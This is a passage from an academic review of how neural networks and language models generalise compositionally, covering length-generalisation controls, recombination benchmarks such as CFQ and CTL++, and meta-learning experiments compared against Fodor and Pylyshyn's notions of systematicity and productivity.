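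Woydt and colleagues treat productivity and systematicity unequally. Any Transformer eventually fails if the problems keep growing, so they do not count such failures against its ability to learn rules. They do count errors that follow no consistent rule, and they think that claiming systematicity requires either inspecting the network's representations or testing it much more broadly on unfamiliar material. They also note that the network accepts at most ten words and produces at most eight colours, which leaves little room to test productivity.

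The 2026 replication adds a test that separates the two kinds of failure. The network learned two functions, *f*, which reverses the order of its two parts, and *g*, which keeps it. It correctly answered every query that used *f* three times, but none when *g* replaced the middle *f*, a change that leaves the length the same. Yet it got both the inner part and the outer step right in 98.8% of cases when these were posed separately. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* attributes this failure to systematicity and the eight-colour stop to productivity, and notes that a single overall score could not distinguish them. Nobody yet knows how people would do on the same queries, so the result does not refute the claim that networks match people under equal standards.

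Griffiths and colleagues are right that it would be unfair to deny networks an ability on grounds that nobody applies to people. But the same score can be weaker evidence of the ability in a model than in a person. A person learns a language from perhaps 10 to 100 million words and a large language model from trillions, so memorised material could explain far more of the model's success. Even if behaviour establishes the ability, it does not establish what produces it. Griffiths and colleagues accept this and conclude that support for symbols as the mechanism of thought will need new kinds of evidence, or a better understanding of how networks produce the same behaviour.

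### Locating recombination and length inside a network

Internal evidence could separate the two abilities if they depended on different parts of a network. *An explainable transformer circuit for compositional generalization* (Tang, Lake and Jazayeri, 2025) identifies the circuit responsible for recombination in a small Transformer. The task resembles Lake and Baroni's. The network receives the colour each symbol stands for and one example of a function, such as swapping two symbols, and must apply the function to other symbols.

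The network solves this by labelling each symbol in the examples with the symbol's place in the question and passing the label on to the matching colour. From the example of the function, it works out which place each output colour should come from, then writes the colour whose label fits. Because the procedure matches places, any symbol can fill any slot, and the network got 98% of 2,000 new episodes right. When Tang and colleagues disabled the components that carry the labels, the labels disappeared from the later stages.

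Function outputs in this task have at most five colours, so the study does not test length. However, the main component that fetches the colours attends to the right one more than 90% of the time for the first three colours of an answer, and after that other components partly take over. The procedure is general across symbols but perhaps not across positions, as one might expect inside a bounded combiner.

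In another task, Liang and colleagues tested how a looped Transformer handles longer chains of relations. Each chain leads from one entity to the next, much like a chain of "mother of" and "father of", and every step matters to the answer. They trained the network on chains of up to 11 relations. One version of it keeps the current entity in a fixed slot and selects the next relation on each pass through its layers. When the researchers put a different entity into the slot, the network applied the next relation to that entity, even at steps beyond the trained length.

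An internal signal marks which relation is ready for use. At a step beyond the trained length, replacing a relation's "ready" state with its "used" state cut accuracy to 9.4%, and adding the signal back restored it to 93.8%. On much longer chains, this signal fades and the contents of the slot deteriorate. On inputs of length 30, the network got 5.5% of the steps in one stretch right. When Liang and colleagues replaced the contents of the slot with those from a matching input of length 20, it got 83.6% right. The network could still apply a relation to an entity, but the state it needed to do so had failed.

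No test score could have shown this, and it nearly separates the rule for combining parts from whatever limits how often the network can apply it. It doesn't fully separate them because Liang and colleagues varied the length of the chains, not which relations and entities the network had encountered together. Fully separating them would require one intervention that destroys performance on long chains but leaves performance on new short combinations intact, and another that does the reverse.

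Internal evidence also can't settle whether such a network counts as productive. If it makes an error at each step with probability *h* and never recovers, the chance of completing *K* steps is (1 − *h*)^*K*. At a 1% error rate, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. Fodor and Pylyshyn would ask whether the errors come from limited resources, as they do when a person loses her place in a long sum. Replacing the contents of the slot is somewhat like giving the network pencil and paper, since accuracy improves without further training. But the researchers supplied the replacement, and the network could not have made it itself.

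## Whether a length test measures only length

A reasoner that gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake completes 10 steps correctly about 90% of the time and 50 steps about 61% of the time. Its rule is as good at step 50 as at step 1, yet a length test would show a drop of almost 30 points. Longer items also introduce new combinations, put words in positions the network never trained on, and require answers longer than any in training. Any of these can lower the score of a system that has the right rule. Researchers can at least partly control for each.

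### Errors that add up

A reasoner that gets each step right with probability *p* completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*, so its success rate falls to *s* after about ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. At 99% accuracy per step, it completes half of its 69-step problems. Raising accuracy by 0.9 percentage points, to 99.9%, lets it complete half of its 693-step problems, which are ten times longer.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, isolated this effect by giving language models both the plan and the knowledge they needed. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than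 half of its runs.

That is faster than a constant error rate of 1% would produce, and the accuracy of single turns fell as the runs went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was below its starting level, so input length alone lowers accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history rose. Earlier errors did not have this effect on models trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps in one turn without a chain of thought, while R1, the version trained to use one, completed over 100.

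So *p*^*t* is only a rough correction, and a researcher has to measure accuracy per step at each length. In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) did this for parity, which means deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an even or odd number of ones. They trained versions of Google's LaMDA to write out the running parity after each bit. On strings longer than any in training, the models made mistakes even in the first few steps, where hardly any errors could have accumulated. When the prompts also included a few worked examples, the largest model's error rate stayed roughly constant from step to step. A length test that scored only final answers would have counted both results as failures on long strings.

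### New pairs in longer chains

A length test can also test recombination, because longer chains are more likely to contain neighbouring pairs that never occurred in training. Suppose that 5% of the possible pairs are missing from training and that test chains draw their pairs at random. A chain of *n* parts has *n* − 1 neighbouring pairs, so it contains at least one new pair with probability 1 − 0.95^(*n* − 1). That probability is about 10% for 3 parts, 37% for 10 and 77% for 30.

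A reasoner that handles every familiar pair and fails on every new one would score 0.95^(*n* − 1). A reasoner that has no trouble with new pairs but makes a random mistake at 5% of the junctions would get the same score at every length. To tell them apart, the researcher has to score the chains without new pairs separately.

SCAN's length split is an extreme case, because 80% of the test commands contain combinations missing from training. Commands like "walk around left thrice" take 24 actions, so a training limit of 22 excludes them all. Newman, Hewitt and colleagues (2020), in *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation*, raised the limit in stages. One of their recurrent networks, which did not have to predict where its output should end, scored between 54% and 61% with limits of 22 to 25 actions. With a limit of 26, training included enough examples of the previously missing pattern for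 the network to score 83%, although all the test commands were still longer than the training commands.

One control is to include every pair of neighbouring relations in training. In the toy language of "mother of" and "father of", the 14 chains up to length three cover all 4 pairs and all 8 triples, so a longer chain is new but contains no new pair or triple. With 20 relations there are 400 pairs and 8,000 triples, and covering them all takes much more training data.

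A test with this control measures something narrower. *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) builds on an existing task in which each letter names a function that turns one of eight symbols into another. For example, "d a b 3" means that b is applied to 3, then a, then d. The usual test uses longer chains than training did, and the Neural Data Router, a modified Transformer, solves it perfectly. *CTL++* divides the functions into two groups. When training chains alternated between the groups and test chains stayed within one, the router averaged 34%. When the arrangements were swapped, it averaged 75%. The router therefore had a serious weakness in recombination despite its perfect length score.

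### Positions that never occurred in training

A longer input can also give a Transformer's position markers values that never occurred in training. In *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023) measured the effect of these markers by varying only the type of marker in a network of about 107 million weights. They trained each version on ten tasks, including copying, addition, parity, SCAN and PCFG SET. In most tasks, training items had lengths up to 20 and test items up to 40.

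Nearly all the networks were close to perfect at the trained lengths. On longer inputs, networks with absolute positions did poorly, as did those with rotary encoding, which many large language models use. ALiBi, which reduces attention to distant words, ranked in the middle. The best explicit method was T5's, which assigns a learned value to each distance between words but one shared value to all distances above a threshold, so longer inputs require no new values. Networks with no position markers did as well as those using T5's method, or better.

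Networks without position markers can still represent position, however. Each word in these networks can draw only on the words before it, and Kazemnejad and colleagues prove that a first layer can recover absolute positions from this alone. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) reports the practical consequence that a model with 1.1 billion weights and no markers, trained on sequences of 2,048 tokens, predicted text less well beyond that length.

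A better control is to train on the position values that longer inputs will need. *Randomized Positional Encodings Boost Length Generalization of Transformers* (2023) does this by randomising the position markers during training. The networks learned to reverse strings of up to 40 symbols and were then tested on strings of 150. With ordinary relative markers, the longer strings produced internal activity unlike anything in training, and the attention pattern for reversing broke down, but with randomised markers the pattern persisted. Shimizu, Taniguchi and Matsuo (2026), in *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers*, go further by drawing the values from a continuous range. Either method lets a researcher increase length while keeping position values within the range used in training.

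### Knowing when to stop

A network that writes an answer one symbol at a time usually ends it with a marker, which it learns to produce from the training examples. Newman and colleagues trained some networks with the marker and others without it, and scored the content of the answers separately from the decision to stop. For SCAN, they supplied the correct length. They also tested the networks on strings of nested brackets that were about ten times longer than the training strings but no more deeply nested, measuring whether the network preferred the right type of closing bracket.

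| Test | Trained with marker, stops by itself | Trained with marker, stopping ignored | Trained without marker, stopping ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets, up to 4 deep | Not measured | 60% | 86% |
| Brackets, up to 6 deep | Not measured | 68% | 98% |
| Brackets, up to 8 deep | Not measured | 68% | 96% |
| SCAN length split, recurrent network | 16% | 18% | 61% |
| SCAN length split, Transformer | 0% | 53% | 58% |

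Blocking the end marker at test time raised the Transformer's score from zero to 53%, so it had failed mostly by stopping too soon. Blocking it hardly helped the recurrent network, which had to be trained without the marker from the start to improve. Its internal states explain the difference. When trained with the marker, the network entered a state for "the answer is over" and stayed there, even when the experimenters forced it to continue. In the bracket task, networks trained with the marker also sorted their internal states by position in the string, which served no purpose and broke down on longer strings.

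Training without the end-of-sequence marker did not consistently help with German-to-English translation. Newman and colleagues suspect that ordinary sentences contain subtler clues to length. *The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) reports the opposite error, in which models trained on long image captions tend to keep writing after they have described everything relevant.

### Length, depth and number of steps

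"Longer" can mean more words, deeper nesting or more steps of reasoning, and one can increase without the others. Anil and colleagues fixed the length of their parity strings at 30 bits and varied only the number of ones, each of which changes the running answer. They trained a model on strings with 10 to 20 ones and tested it on strings with 1 to 30. It scored 100% within the trained range and no better than chance outside it.

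The test strings had no more tokens than the training strings and no new positions, and the answer was always a single word, so problems with positions or stopping could not explain the failure. The failure was not specific to longer problems either, because the untrained range included strings with fewer than 10 ones. Anil and colleagues infer that the model counted the ones in parallel and had learned an answer for each count. A rule that flips the answer each time a one appears would have worked for both fewer and more ones than in training.

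They found a related pattern with computer programs that assign true or false to variables. A program can have many lines but only short chains of dependence if most of its variables don't depend on one another. The model handled programs with more operations than any in training if the longest chain leading to the queried variable was of a familiar length. The number of lines was therefore a poor measure of how hard a program was for the model.

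*Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) builds this separation into its test problems. Each problem contains two paths through a network of nodes, and the model must decide which of two end points is reachable from a starting node. Training proofs take 3 to 6 steps and test proofs take 7 to 12. The generator adds fewer side nodes when the path is longer, so every test problem has 28 nodes and 38 connections.

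The amount of computation also varies in looped Transformers. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) varied the number of passes through the layers and the number of steps in the problem separately. A network trained on paths of 1 to 5 steps, with 5 to 8 passes, had perfect accuracy on paths of up to 8 steps and fell to chance at 10. Up to 8 steps, it needed at least as many passes as the path had steps. If that pattern continued, a path of 10 steps would need at least 10 passes, more than the network used in training. The drop to chance may therefore reflect the untrained number of passes as much as the untrained path length. Extra passes did not reduce accuracy on shorter paths, but there the network may only have had to keep an answer it had already reached. *Looped Transformers* (2026), a survey, accordingly asks researchers to report the number of reasoning steps and the number of passes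 in both training and testing.

The length of a written answer also differs from the number of steps a problem requires. *Through the Valley* (2025) trained small language models on 8,000 long chains of thought, then tested them on arithmetic problems with a fixed number of required steps. One model's answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, though the problems required no more steps, and its accuracy fell by 30%. The training also changed the model in other ways, so this does not prove that the longer answers caused the drop.

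Two length tests with the same step counts can differ a good deal in difficulty if their problems differ in width, meaning the number of branches. *Boule or Baguette?* (2026) found that networks answering directly lost accuracy on untrained distances faster when a problem had more branches, while networks that wrote out their reasoning kept their accuracy.

### Which tasks generalise in length

Even with the same network and training lengths, generalisation to longer sequences depends on the task. In *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?*, Zhou, Bradley and colleagues (2023) trained a Transformer to count from one number to another in sequences of up to 50 numbers, and it then counted almost perfectly through sequences of 100. Transformers do not generalise like this on parity or ordinary addition.

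They explain the difference with RASP-L, a small programming language that mimics what a Transformer can do. Its programs have no loops, and each line corresponds to at most one layer. The RASP-L conjecture is that a Transformer trained to near-perfect accuracy on a task is likely to generalise in length under three conditions:

1. A single Transformer with fixed weights can solve the task at every length.
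2. A programmer can write that solution in RASP-L.
3. The training data rule out every shorter RASP-L program that gives wrong answers elsewhere.

The third condition explains how a network can learn the wrong solution from perfect data. For example, a table of answers for 10 to 20 ones fits every training string. Zhou and colleagues call the conjecture phenomenological because it predicts on which tasks networks will generalise without claiming that they run the RASP-L program. They do not expect perfect generalisation to unlimited lengths. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions even the weaker claim that a short program makes a task easy to learn, because large networks start out mixing many computations.

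Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) formalised and proved part of the conjecture in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*. Their theorem concerns an idealised learner that is given the correct output for every input up to length *n*/2 and picks nearly the simplest Transformer that fits. If one algorithm solves the task at all lengths, and uses position only to look at nearby words or to follow a repeating pattern, then for every *n* above some threshold, the Transformer it picks is correct up to length *n*. Conversely, if the learner succeeds for all such *n* without needing ever more complex Transformers, such an algorithm exists.

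Because the preference for simplicity leaves only finitely many algorithms, long enough inputs rule out every wrong one, much as in Ahuja and Mansouri's proof for finite sets of models. The theorem doesn't give the threshold or show that ordinary training behaves like the idealised learner. It also doesn't strictly rule out success from *n*/2 to *n* on tasks outside the class.

Huang and colleagues use C-RASP, a language based on counting, to decide which tasks are in the class. A C-RASP program can check whether a string has more *a*'s than *b*'s, or whether its brackets balance. They prove that no C-RASP program computes parity, and that copying arbitrary strings and adding long numbers are also outside the class. Copying fails because the second half of an input can receive only a summary of the first half, and the size of that summary grows with the logarithm of the input's length.

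They tested the theory by training Transformers on strings of up to 50 symbols and testing them on strings of 101 to 150. Of 17 simple formal languages, 13 have C-RASP programs, and the Transformers generalised on those and failed on the other four. Recurrent networks had done well on all 17 in earlier work, so a length score partly measures how well the task suits the network.

Later work examines how long the training sequences have to be. *Non-Asymptotic Length Generalization* (2025) and Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, gave the first answers, for networks of one or two layers. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, then proved that no computable bound on this length exists for C-RASP programs of depth two or more. Their proof builds, for any polynomial equation, a program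 that accepts some string only if the equation has a solution in whole numbers. With a computable bound, one could decide whether any given equation has such a solution by trying every string up to the bound. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no method can decide this for every equation.

The results are better for Transformers that store numbers with fixed precision, as real computers do. Yang and colleagues prove that training strings of exponential length are enough, and sometimes necessary, where the exponent depends on the size of the shortest program for the task. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) shows that if two such Transformers agree on every string up to some length *C*, they agree at every length. Training strings shorter than *C* provide no guarantee. A few long examples can also be more useful than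 many short ones. With a two-letter alphabet and a *C* of 20, the paper's guarantee requires about a million times as many examples for strings of up to 20 letters as for strings of up to 60.

The number of examples may also explain an apparent exception. C-RASP cannot express parity in general, but it can express parity for strings with at most *k* ones, and Transformers fail on that task too when *k* is 50. In *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression*, Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove that a number of examples exponential in *k* is enough for this task, while a polynomial number is enough for checking whether a string has more than *k* ones. These are upper bounds, so they suggest but do not prove that the parity task needs exponentially many examples.

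The discussion so far concerns Transformers that answer directly or run a fixed number of layers. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reports better results on copying, parity and addition when the number of passes grows with the problem. A chain of thought also adds computation, but in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) prove that, with a fixed stock of symbols, length generalisation is guaranteed only for tasks in TC⁰, a class of problems that constant-depth circuits can solve. Most computer scientists believe that evaluating nested true-or-false formulas is not in that class.

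The barrier disappears if the model can label each memory location with its own symbol and write down only the changes to each location. Kraus and colleagues prove that an idealised learner can then simulate any Turing machine at lengths beyond training. *A Theory for Length Generalization in Learning to Reason* (2024) takes a different approach and reaches a compatible conclusion, that a step-by-step reasoner generalises if everything it needs for the next step lies within a bounded distance. In both results, success on long problems depends on how the problem is written down as well as on the rule.

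### Controls for a clean length test

These results suggest the following design.

1. Measure accuracy per step at every length, and compare the final score with what those errors alone would produce.
2. Include in training every neighbouring pair that the test uses, and every triple if possible.
3. Make sure the position markers take the same range of values in training and testing.
4. Score the content of answers and the decision to stop separately.
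5. Vary the number of words, the depth and the number of steps one at a time, and report how much computation the network used.
6. Choose a task that this type of network can solve at all lengths, or at least say whether it can.

Anil and colleagues came close to this with parity. They added dummy symbols so that every input and every written solution had the same number of tokens, and each step was the same distance from the bit it needed. New pairs were hardly an issue, because only four pairs of zeros and ones are possible. The changes helped, but the models still did much worse on long strings. They attribute this to distractors: the models could not pick out the right bit when the string contained more bits than usual.

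Fodor and Pylyshyn would probably accept some of these controls and reject others. Accumulated errors are a limit on performance, and unfamiliar position markers can count as one too. Someone who understands "jump twice", however, knows that the answer ends after two jumps, so an experimenter who supplies the length supplies part of the meaning. Picking out the right bit is also part of applying the rule, so a network that fails because it can't do this lacks something a productive reasoner needs.

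A system that passes the clean test can repeat a known operation on its own results more often than it did in training. Productivity in the 1988 sense requires this ability, but also more. The second control, which keeps new pairs out of the test, also removes most of the evidence that the system uses general rules over constituents. The line-climber, which cannot switch from "mother of" to "father of", would pass a clean test on its own kind of chain. The Neural Data Router shows that trained networks can have a milder form of this pattern.

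The clean test also stops at some finite length. Under the theorem by Henry and colleagues, agreement up to length *C* guarantees agreement at every length, but only because the memory of the networks it covers can change a limited number of times, however long the input is. These networks can handle unlimited strings because they eventually have nothing further to keep track of, which is quite different from what Fodor and Pylyshyn meant by thinking ever more complex thoughts.

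The construction by Kraus and colleagues is closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's picture of a fixed set of instructions with an expandable tape. But the model still needs an unlimited supply of new labels, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from a finite stock of parts. Writing the labels as numerals would make the alphabet finite again, but it would also bring back the barrier.

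## Whether a recombination test measures only recombination

Withholding a combination usually makes the test items longer than the training items, because longer items have more places where the combination can occur and so are more likely to end up in the test set. The toy split, for example, trains on nine short chains and tests on the five that place "father of" directly before "mother of". No chain in either set has more than three relations, but the test chains average 2.8 and the training chains 2.2.

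The contexts of the parts change too. Six of the nine training chains begin with "mother of", but four of the five test chains begin with "father of". Only the overall frequencies stay the same, since each relation makes up half of each set.

A fairer comparison uses items that differ only in whether they contain the withheld pair. "Father of father of father of" and "father of father of mother of" have the same length and opening, but only the second contains the withheld pair. In a larger language, a researcher could set aside many such matched items and report the difference in accuracy, whereas most recombination tests report a single score.

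### Atom and compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, replaced hand-picked pairs with a measure of how much a train-test split requires recombination. In their terms, an item's atoms are the basic rules that generate it, and its compounds are the ways it combines those rules. If the training questions are "Who directed Inception?" and "Did Christopher Nolan produce Goldfinger?", then "Who produced Inception?" combines familiar atoms into a new compound. A good split should keep the proportions of atoms nearly the same in training and testing while making the proportions of compounds differ as much as possible.

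Suppose that item *k* makes up a share *p*ₖ of the training distribution *P* and a share *q*ₖ of the test distribution *Q*. The overlap between the two distributions is

C_α(P‖Q) = Σₖ pₖ^α · qₖ^(1−α)

and the divergence is 1 minus the overlap. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. Keysers and colleagues set α to 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds.

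The toy split gives a small example, if the two relations are the atoms and neighbouring pairs are the compounds.

| Neighbouring pair | Share in training (*p*) | Share in test (*q*) | *p*^0.1 · *q*^0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| mother of, mother of | 4/11 | 1/9 | 0.125 |
| mother of, father of | 3/11 | 2/9 | 0.227 |
| father of, father of | 4/11 | 1/9 | 0.125 |
| father of, mother of | 0 | 5/9 | 0 |

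The last column adds up to 0.48, so the compound divergence is 0.52. The atom divergence is zero. Moving the single chain "father of mother of" from the test set to the training set cuts the compound divergence to 0.06, because raising a training share to the power 0.1 makes a small share count almost as much as a large one. α is set low so that the divergence depends mainly on whether a compound occurs in training at all. The full method also counts larger compounds, and weights them to avoid counting a compound twice when it nearly always occurs inside a bigger one.

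The measure does not control for length. It compares proportions, so the toy split has zero atom divergence even though its test chains are about a quarter longer. Lengths also differ in CFQ, a set of 239,357 questions that Keysers and colleagues built for testing whether a network can translate them into database queries. In their three splits with the highest compound divergence, training queries were on average 73% to 84% as long as test queries. In the splits they made from SCAN by the same method, the figure was 63% to 76%.

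Three types of network scored at least 97% on a random split of CFQ and between 15% and 19% on the high-divergence splits. Keysers and colleagues checked whether length could explain the drop in accuracy. Across many splits, compound divergence accounted for 81% to 88% of the variation in accuracy, and the ratio of average lengths for only 11% to 22%. This is good evidence that length was not the main cause, although they had built most of the splits specifically to vary divergence, which made an effect of length harder to detect. Accuracy on a split by output length was also lower than the split's modest compound divergence of 0.18 would predict, and on one high-divergence split the wrong answers were about 20% too short. Their algorithm builds a split one item at a time while keeping atom and compound divergence near their targets, so it could presumably keep average length near a target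 as well.

How often each part appears in training matters as much as length. *Compositional Generalization and Natural Language Variation* (2020) adapts the method to data that was not generated from a known grammar, and relaxes the condition on atoms so that each needs to occur only once or more in training. A low score on such a split can mean that the network fails to recombine parts, or that it did not properly learn a part it saw only once. The same doubt arises with the word "jump" in SCAN.

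### What the training data have to show

*Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* (2019) asks whether a training set contains enough information to determine the right answers. If the training data never show what a function does to some value, many functions fit the data equally well, and a network that learns a function other than the intended one has not made a mistake. The paper therefore calls a split fair if a simple baseline that learns each function separately and composes the results can learn the task perfectly.

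All three structural cases in COGS are unfair by this standard, as *Type Diversity Enables Transformers to Generalise Compositionally* points out. Nothing in the training sentences shows how a modified phrase such as "the cake on the table" works as a subject. The paper argues that it is still reasonable to expect the right answer, because the aim is to generalise as people do, and people manage such sentences easily. Both positions are sensible, but they concern different abilities. An unfair test measures whether a network guesses as people do, but it takes a fair test to show that the network had the information and failed to use it.

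*CTL++* is fair in this sense. The Neural Data Router failed on it despite its perfect score on longer chains. The test has 32 functions and eight symbols, and in its two main versions the training data include every function applied alone to every symbol. A network that learned those 256 facts and applied one function after another would get every chain right. Training and test chains both have at most six functions. Csordás and colleagues withhold from training either the chains whose functions all come from one of two groups or the chains that alternate between the groups.

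| Network | Train on alternating chains, test within a group | Train within a group, test on alternating chains |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent, reading in both directions | 95% | 100% |
| Transformer | 21% | 75% |
| Neural Data Router | 34% | 75% |

All three networks scored perfectly on new chains of the kind they had trained on. Chance accuracy is 12.5%. The averages of 75% combine strong and weaker runs, with the router scoring above 95% in about a third of its 25 runs and lower in the rest.

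The router's internal activity suggests why some runs failed. In a failed run, the router had two internal codes for the symbol 6, one used when a function from the first group produced it and the other when a function from the second group did. Functions in the first group had never received the second code as input, so they could not use it. Successful runs had a single code for each symbol. A symbol with two incompatible codes isn't a constituent in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because it does not recur as the same thing in different expressions. *CTL++* therefore comes unusually close to measuring what they meant.

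A third version measures how much overlap in training a network needs between two separate paths. Functions on each path work in two stages, and the paths share some second-stage functions during training. To reach 100% on chains that cross from one path to the other, the router needed 16 of the 32 functions to be shared, each with about six of the eight symbols in common. Csordás and colleagues consider that much overlap unrealistic for real data.

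Length still affects the scores somewhat. Every neighbouring pair in a test chain is new, so a chain of six functions contains five new pairs. A network that handled each new pair correctly 80% of the time would complete only about 33% of such chains. Accuracy on chains of two functions would measure the ability itself, because these chains contain only one new pair.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

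The recombination tests so far train a network on one language and withhold some of its sentences. In meta-learning for compositionality, Lake and Baroni change the language in every training episode, which trains the network to learn new languages from a few examples.

1. A program generates a random grammar. Four invented words each stand for one colour, and three others are functions that repeat or rearrange the colours around them.
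2. The program writes about 14 study examples, which are phrases paired with the right sequences of colours, and up to ten queries, which are phrases without answers.
3. The network receives the study examples and a query together as one long input and writes a sequence of colours. It also has to reproduce the answers to the study examples.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the next episode uses another grammar. There are 100,000 episodes, and because no word keeps its meaning, the network can't succeed by memorising a vocabulary.
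5. Lake and Baroni then fix the weights and test the network on a grammar that was not among the training grammars.

In the test grammar, "dax" means red, "wif" green and "lug" blue. "Fep" triples the colour before it, so "dax fep" is three reds. "Wif blicket dax" is green, red, green. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after it, so "wif blicket dax kiki lug" is blue, green, red, green.

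Twenty-five people learned the same grammar from the same 14 examples, which stayed on the screen, and answered 80.7% of the queries correctly. The network answered 82.4% correctly when it sampled its answers. When it gave its most probable answer, it answered all of them correctly, at least in the most systematic of ten runs. It also made some of the same kinds of mistake as people, such as giving one colour for each word. Some of this similarity comes from training, because Lake and Baroni mixed typical human errors into the training answers at roughly the rates they had observed.

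On queries whose answers were longer than any in the study examples, people scored 72.5% and the network 77.8%. This tested generalization to longer answers only for people, because the network's training episodes had contained answers of up to eight colours. The network in effect has two training sets, the current study examples and all the earlier episodes, so a phrase that is new relative to the study examples can still be common in the earlier episodes.

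A test of new combinations may also measure something besides recombination. Lake and Baroni also trained networks for SCAN and COGS, using episodes in which words of the same type exchanged meanings. The networks had error rates below 1% on "jump", on two other recombination tests in SCAN, and on the 18 lexical cases in COGS. They got every answer wrong on SCAN's length split and the three structural cases in COGS. Lake and Baroni attribute these failures to productivity, which they call "largely distinct from systematicity". But the episodes had given the networks practice at exchanging words and none at producing longer answers. One of the COGS failures also involves a phrase in a new role rather than greater depth. The scores therefore seem to match what the networks had practised at least as closely as they match the division between systematicity and productivity.

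Lake and Baroni concede much of this. They say that the method works when practice has made the new episode similar to the training episodes, and that it will not enable a standard network to generalize beyond them. *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks* objects that the evidence for this line of methods is accuracy on new episodes drawn from the training distribution. The paper calls on researchers to vary the grammar beyond the regularities of training before they call a network systematic.

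### Small changes to the rules

Goodale and Mascarenhas tried such variations on Lake and Baroni's most systematic network. They first kept the test grammar and study examples, generated 100 new query phrases, and tried every assignment of words to colours. The network got 51 phrases right under every assignment, 24 under only some, and 25 under none.

The parts of a test item can interact so that the item no longer tests the rule. Here A is a colour that the examples use with functions, and H is the held-out colour, which the examples show only by itself. The phrase "A surround H after H thrice" should give H H H A H A, but the network produced this in only 46% of trials. It succeeded on "H surround H after H thrice", which differs only in the first word and which Lake and Baroni had used in their own evaluation. The correct answer to this second phrase is six discs of one colour, so a network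 that put the two halves in the wrong order would still get it right.

Goodale and Mascarenhas report only one reply, a private suggestion from Brenden Lake that they shuffle the study examples in case the fixed order was causing the errors. Shuffling raised accuracy on the phrase from 46% to 64%, but it also showed that the network is sensitive to another irrelevant detail, the order of the examples. Accuracy also depended on which colour was held out. In the original order, the network scored 62% when the colour was green and 16% when it was yellow.

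Goodale and Mascarenhas then replaced "thrice" with a word that repeats a colour *n* times, and showed the network examples of it. Every function in the training episodes produced between two and eight colours.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Repeat 2 to 8 times | Learned, with accuracy falling as *n* rises |
| Repeat once | Not learned |
| Repeat 9 times | Not learned |
| Repeat 4 times, after retraining without rules of that length | Not reliably learned |

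Outside the trained range, the network could not even copy an answer that appeared in its study examples. It had also seen long outputs less often than short ones, which may explain the decline from length two to length eight. But a new network trained equally often on all lengths struggled to generalise at all, so balancing the lengths did not solve the problem.

Only the failure at nine repetitions looks like a problem of length, and the network had never written a ninth colour, so that failure is weak evidence about any rule. Length cannot explain the other two failures, because repeating once is shorter than anything in the training range and repeating four times falls in the middle of it. It is less clear that these two are failures of systematicity, since a word that means "repeat four times" is a new part, not a new combination of known parts. The network lacks the ability to infer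 such a part from examples, which recombination presupposes. The phrase about A and H is better evidence against systematicity, because the network had already shown that it could use every word in it.

Goodale and Mascarenhas did not test people on these variations, but they strongly suspect that people would do better. They are very likely right about "repeat four times".

### Small model, large models and three cues

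*Compositional-ARC* (Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) moved meta-learning for compositionality from invented words to coloured shapes on a 10 × 10 grid. In each episode, three cues signal three changes. For example, an L-shaped object might rotate, a green object might move one cell to the right, and any object that shares its grid with a certain second object might grow to the left. Of the 12 study examples, six show one cue and six show two together. The query shows an object with all three cues, and the model has to draw the result.

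The study trained a Transformer with 5.7 million weights on 82,908 episodes and tested it on 8,546 others that combined the three changes in ways absent from training. It also prompted large language models with the same test. As a control, it used an easier version whose three examples already showed all three cues together.

| Model | Examples show three cues | Examples show one or two cues |
|---|---|---|
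| GPT-4o | 22.3% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.1% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 64.0% | 0.5% |
| 8-billion-weight model specialised in grid puzzles | 95.7% | 0.7% |
| The same, trained further on the test's study examples | Not tested | 78.2% |
| Small Transformer | 99.9% | 78.3% |

Over four different divisions of the data, the small Transformer averaged 87% on the harder version.

The small Transformer's score is good evidence that it can combine familiar changes in new sets of three. Comparing it with the language models is much less informative, because the test is not the same for both. The small Transformer had already answered queries with three cues in thousands of training episodes, so only the particular set of changes was new to it. The language models had only the prompt, in which no example has more than two cues. They had to work out the format, infer what each cue means, and then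 apply three changes after seeing at most two applied together. That last step slightly increases depth, so it partly tests productivity.

The easier version separates some of these demands. GPT-4o drew the right grid only 22% of the time even when the examples showed exactly the combination it needed, so much of its difficulty was not with recombination. o3-mini gives better evidence of a failure to recombine. Its accuracy fell from 64% on the easier version to below 1% on the harder one, and in over 30% of its errors it made one of the three changes and left out the others. All three general-purpose models date from 2024 or early 2025, and current models may do much better.

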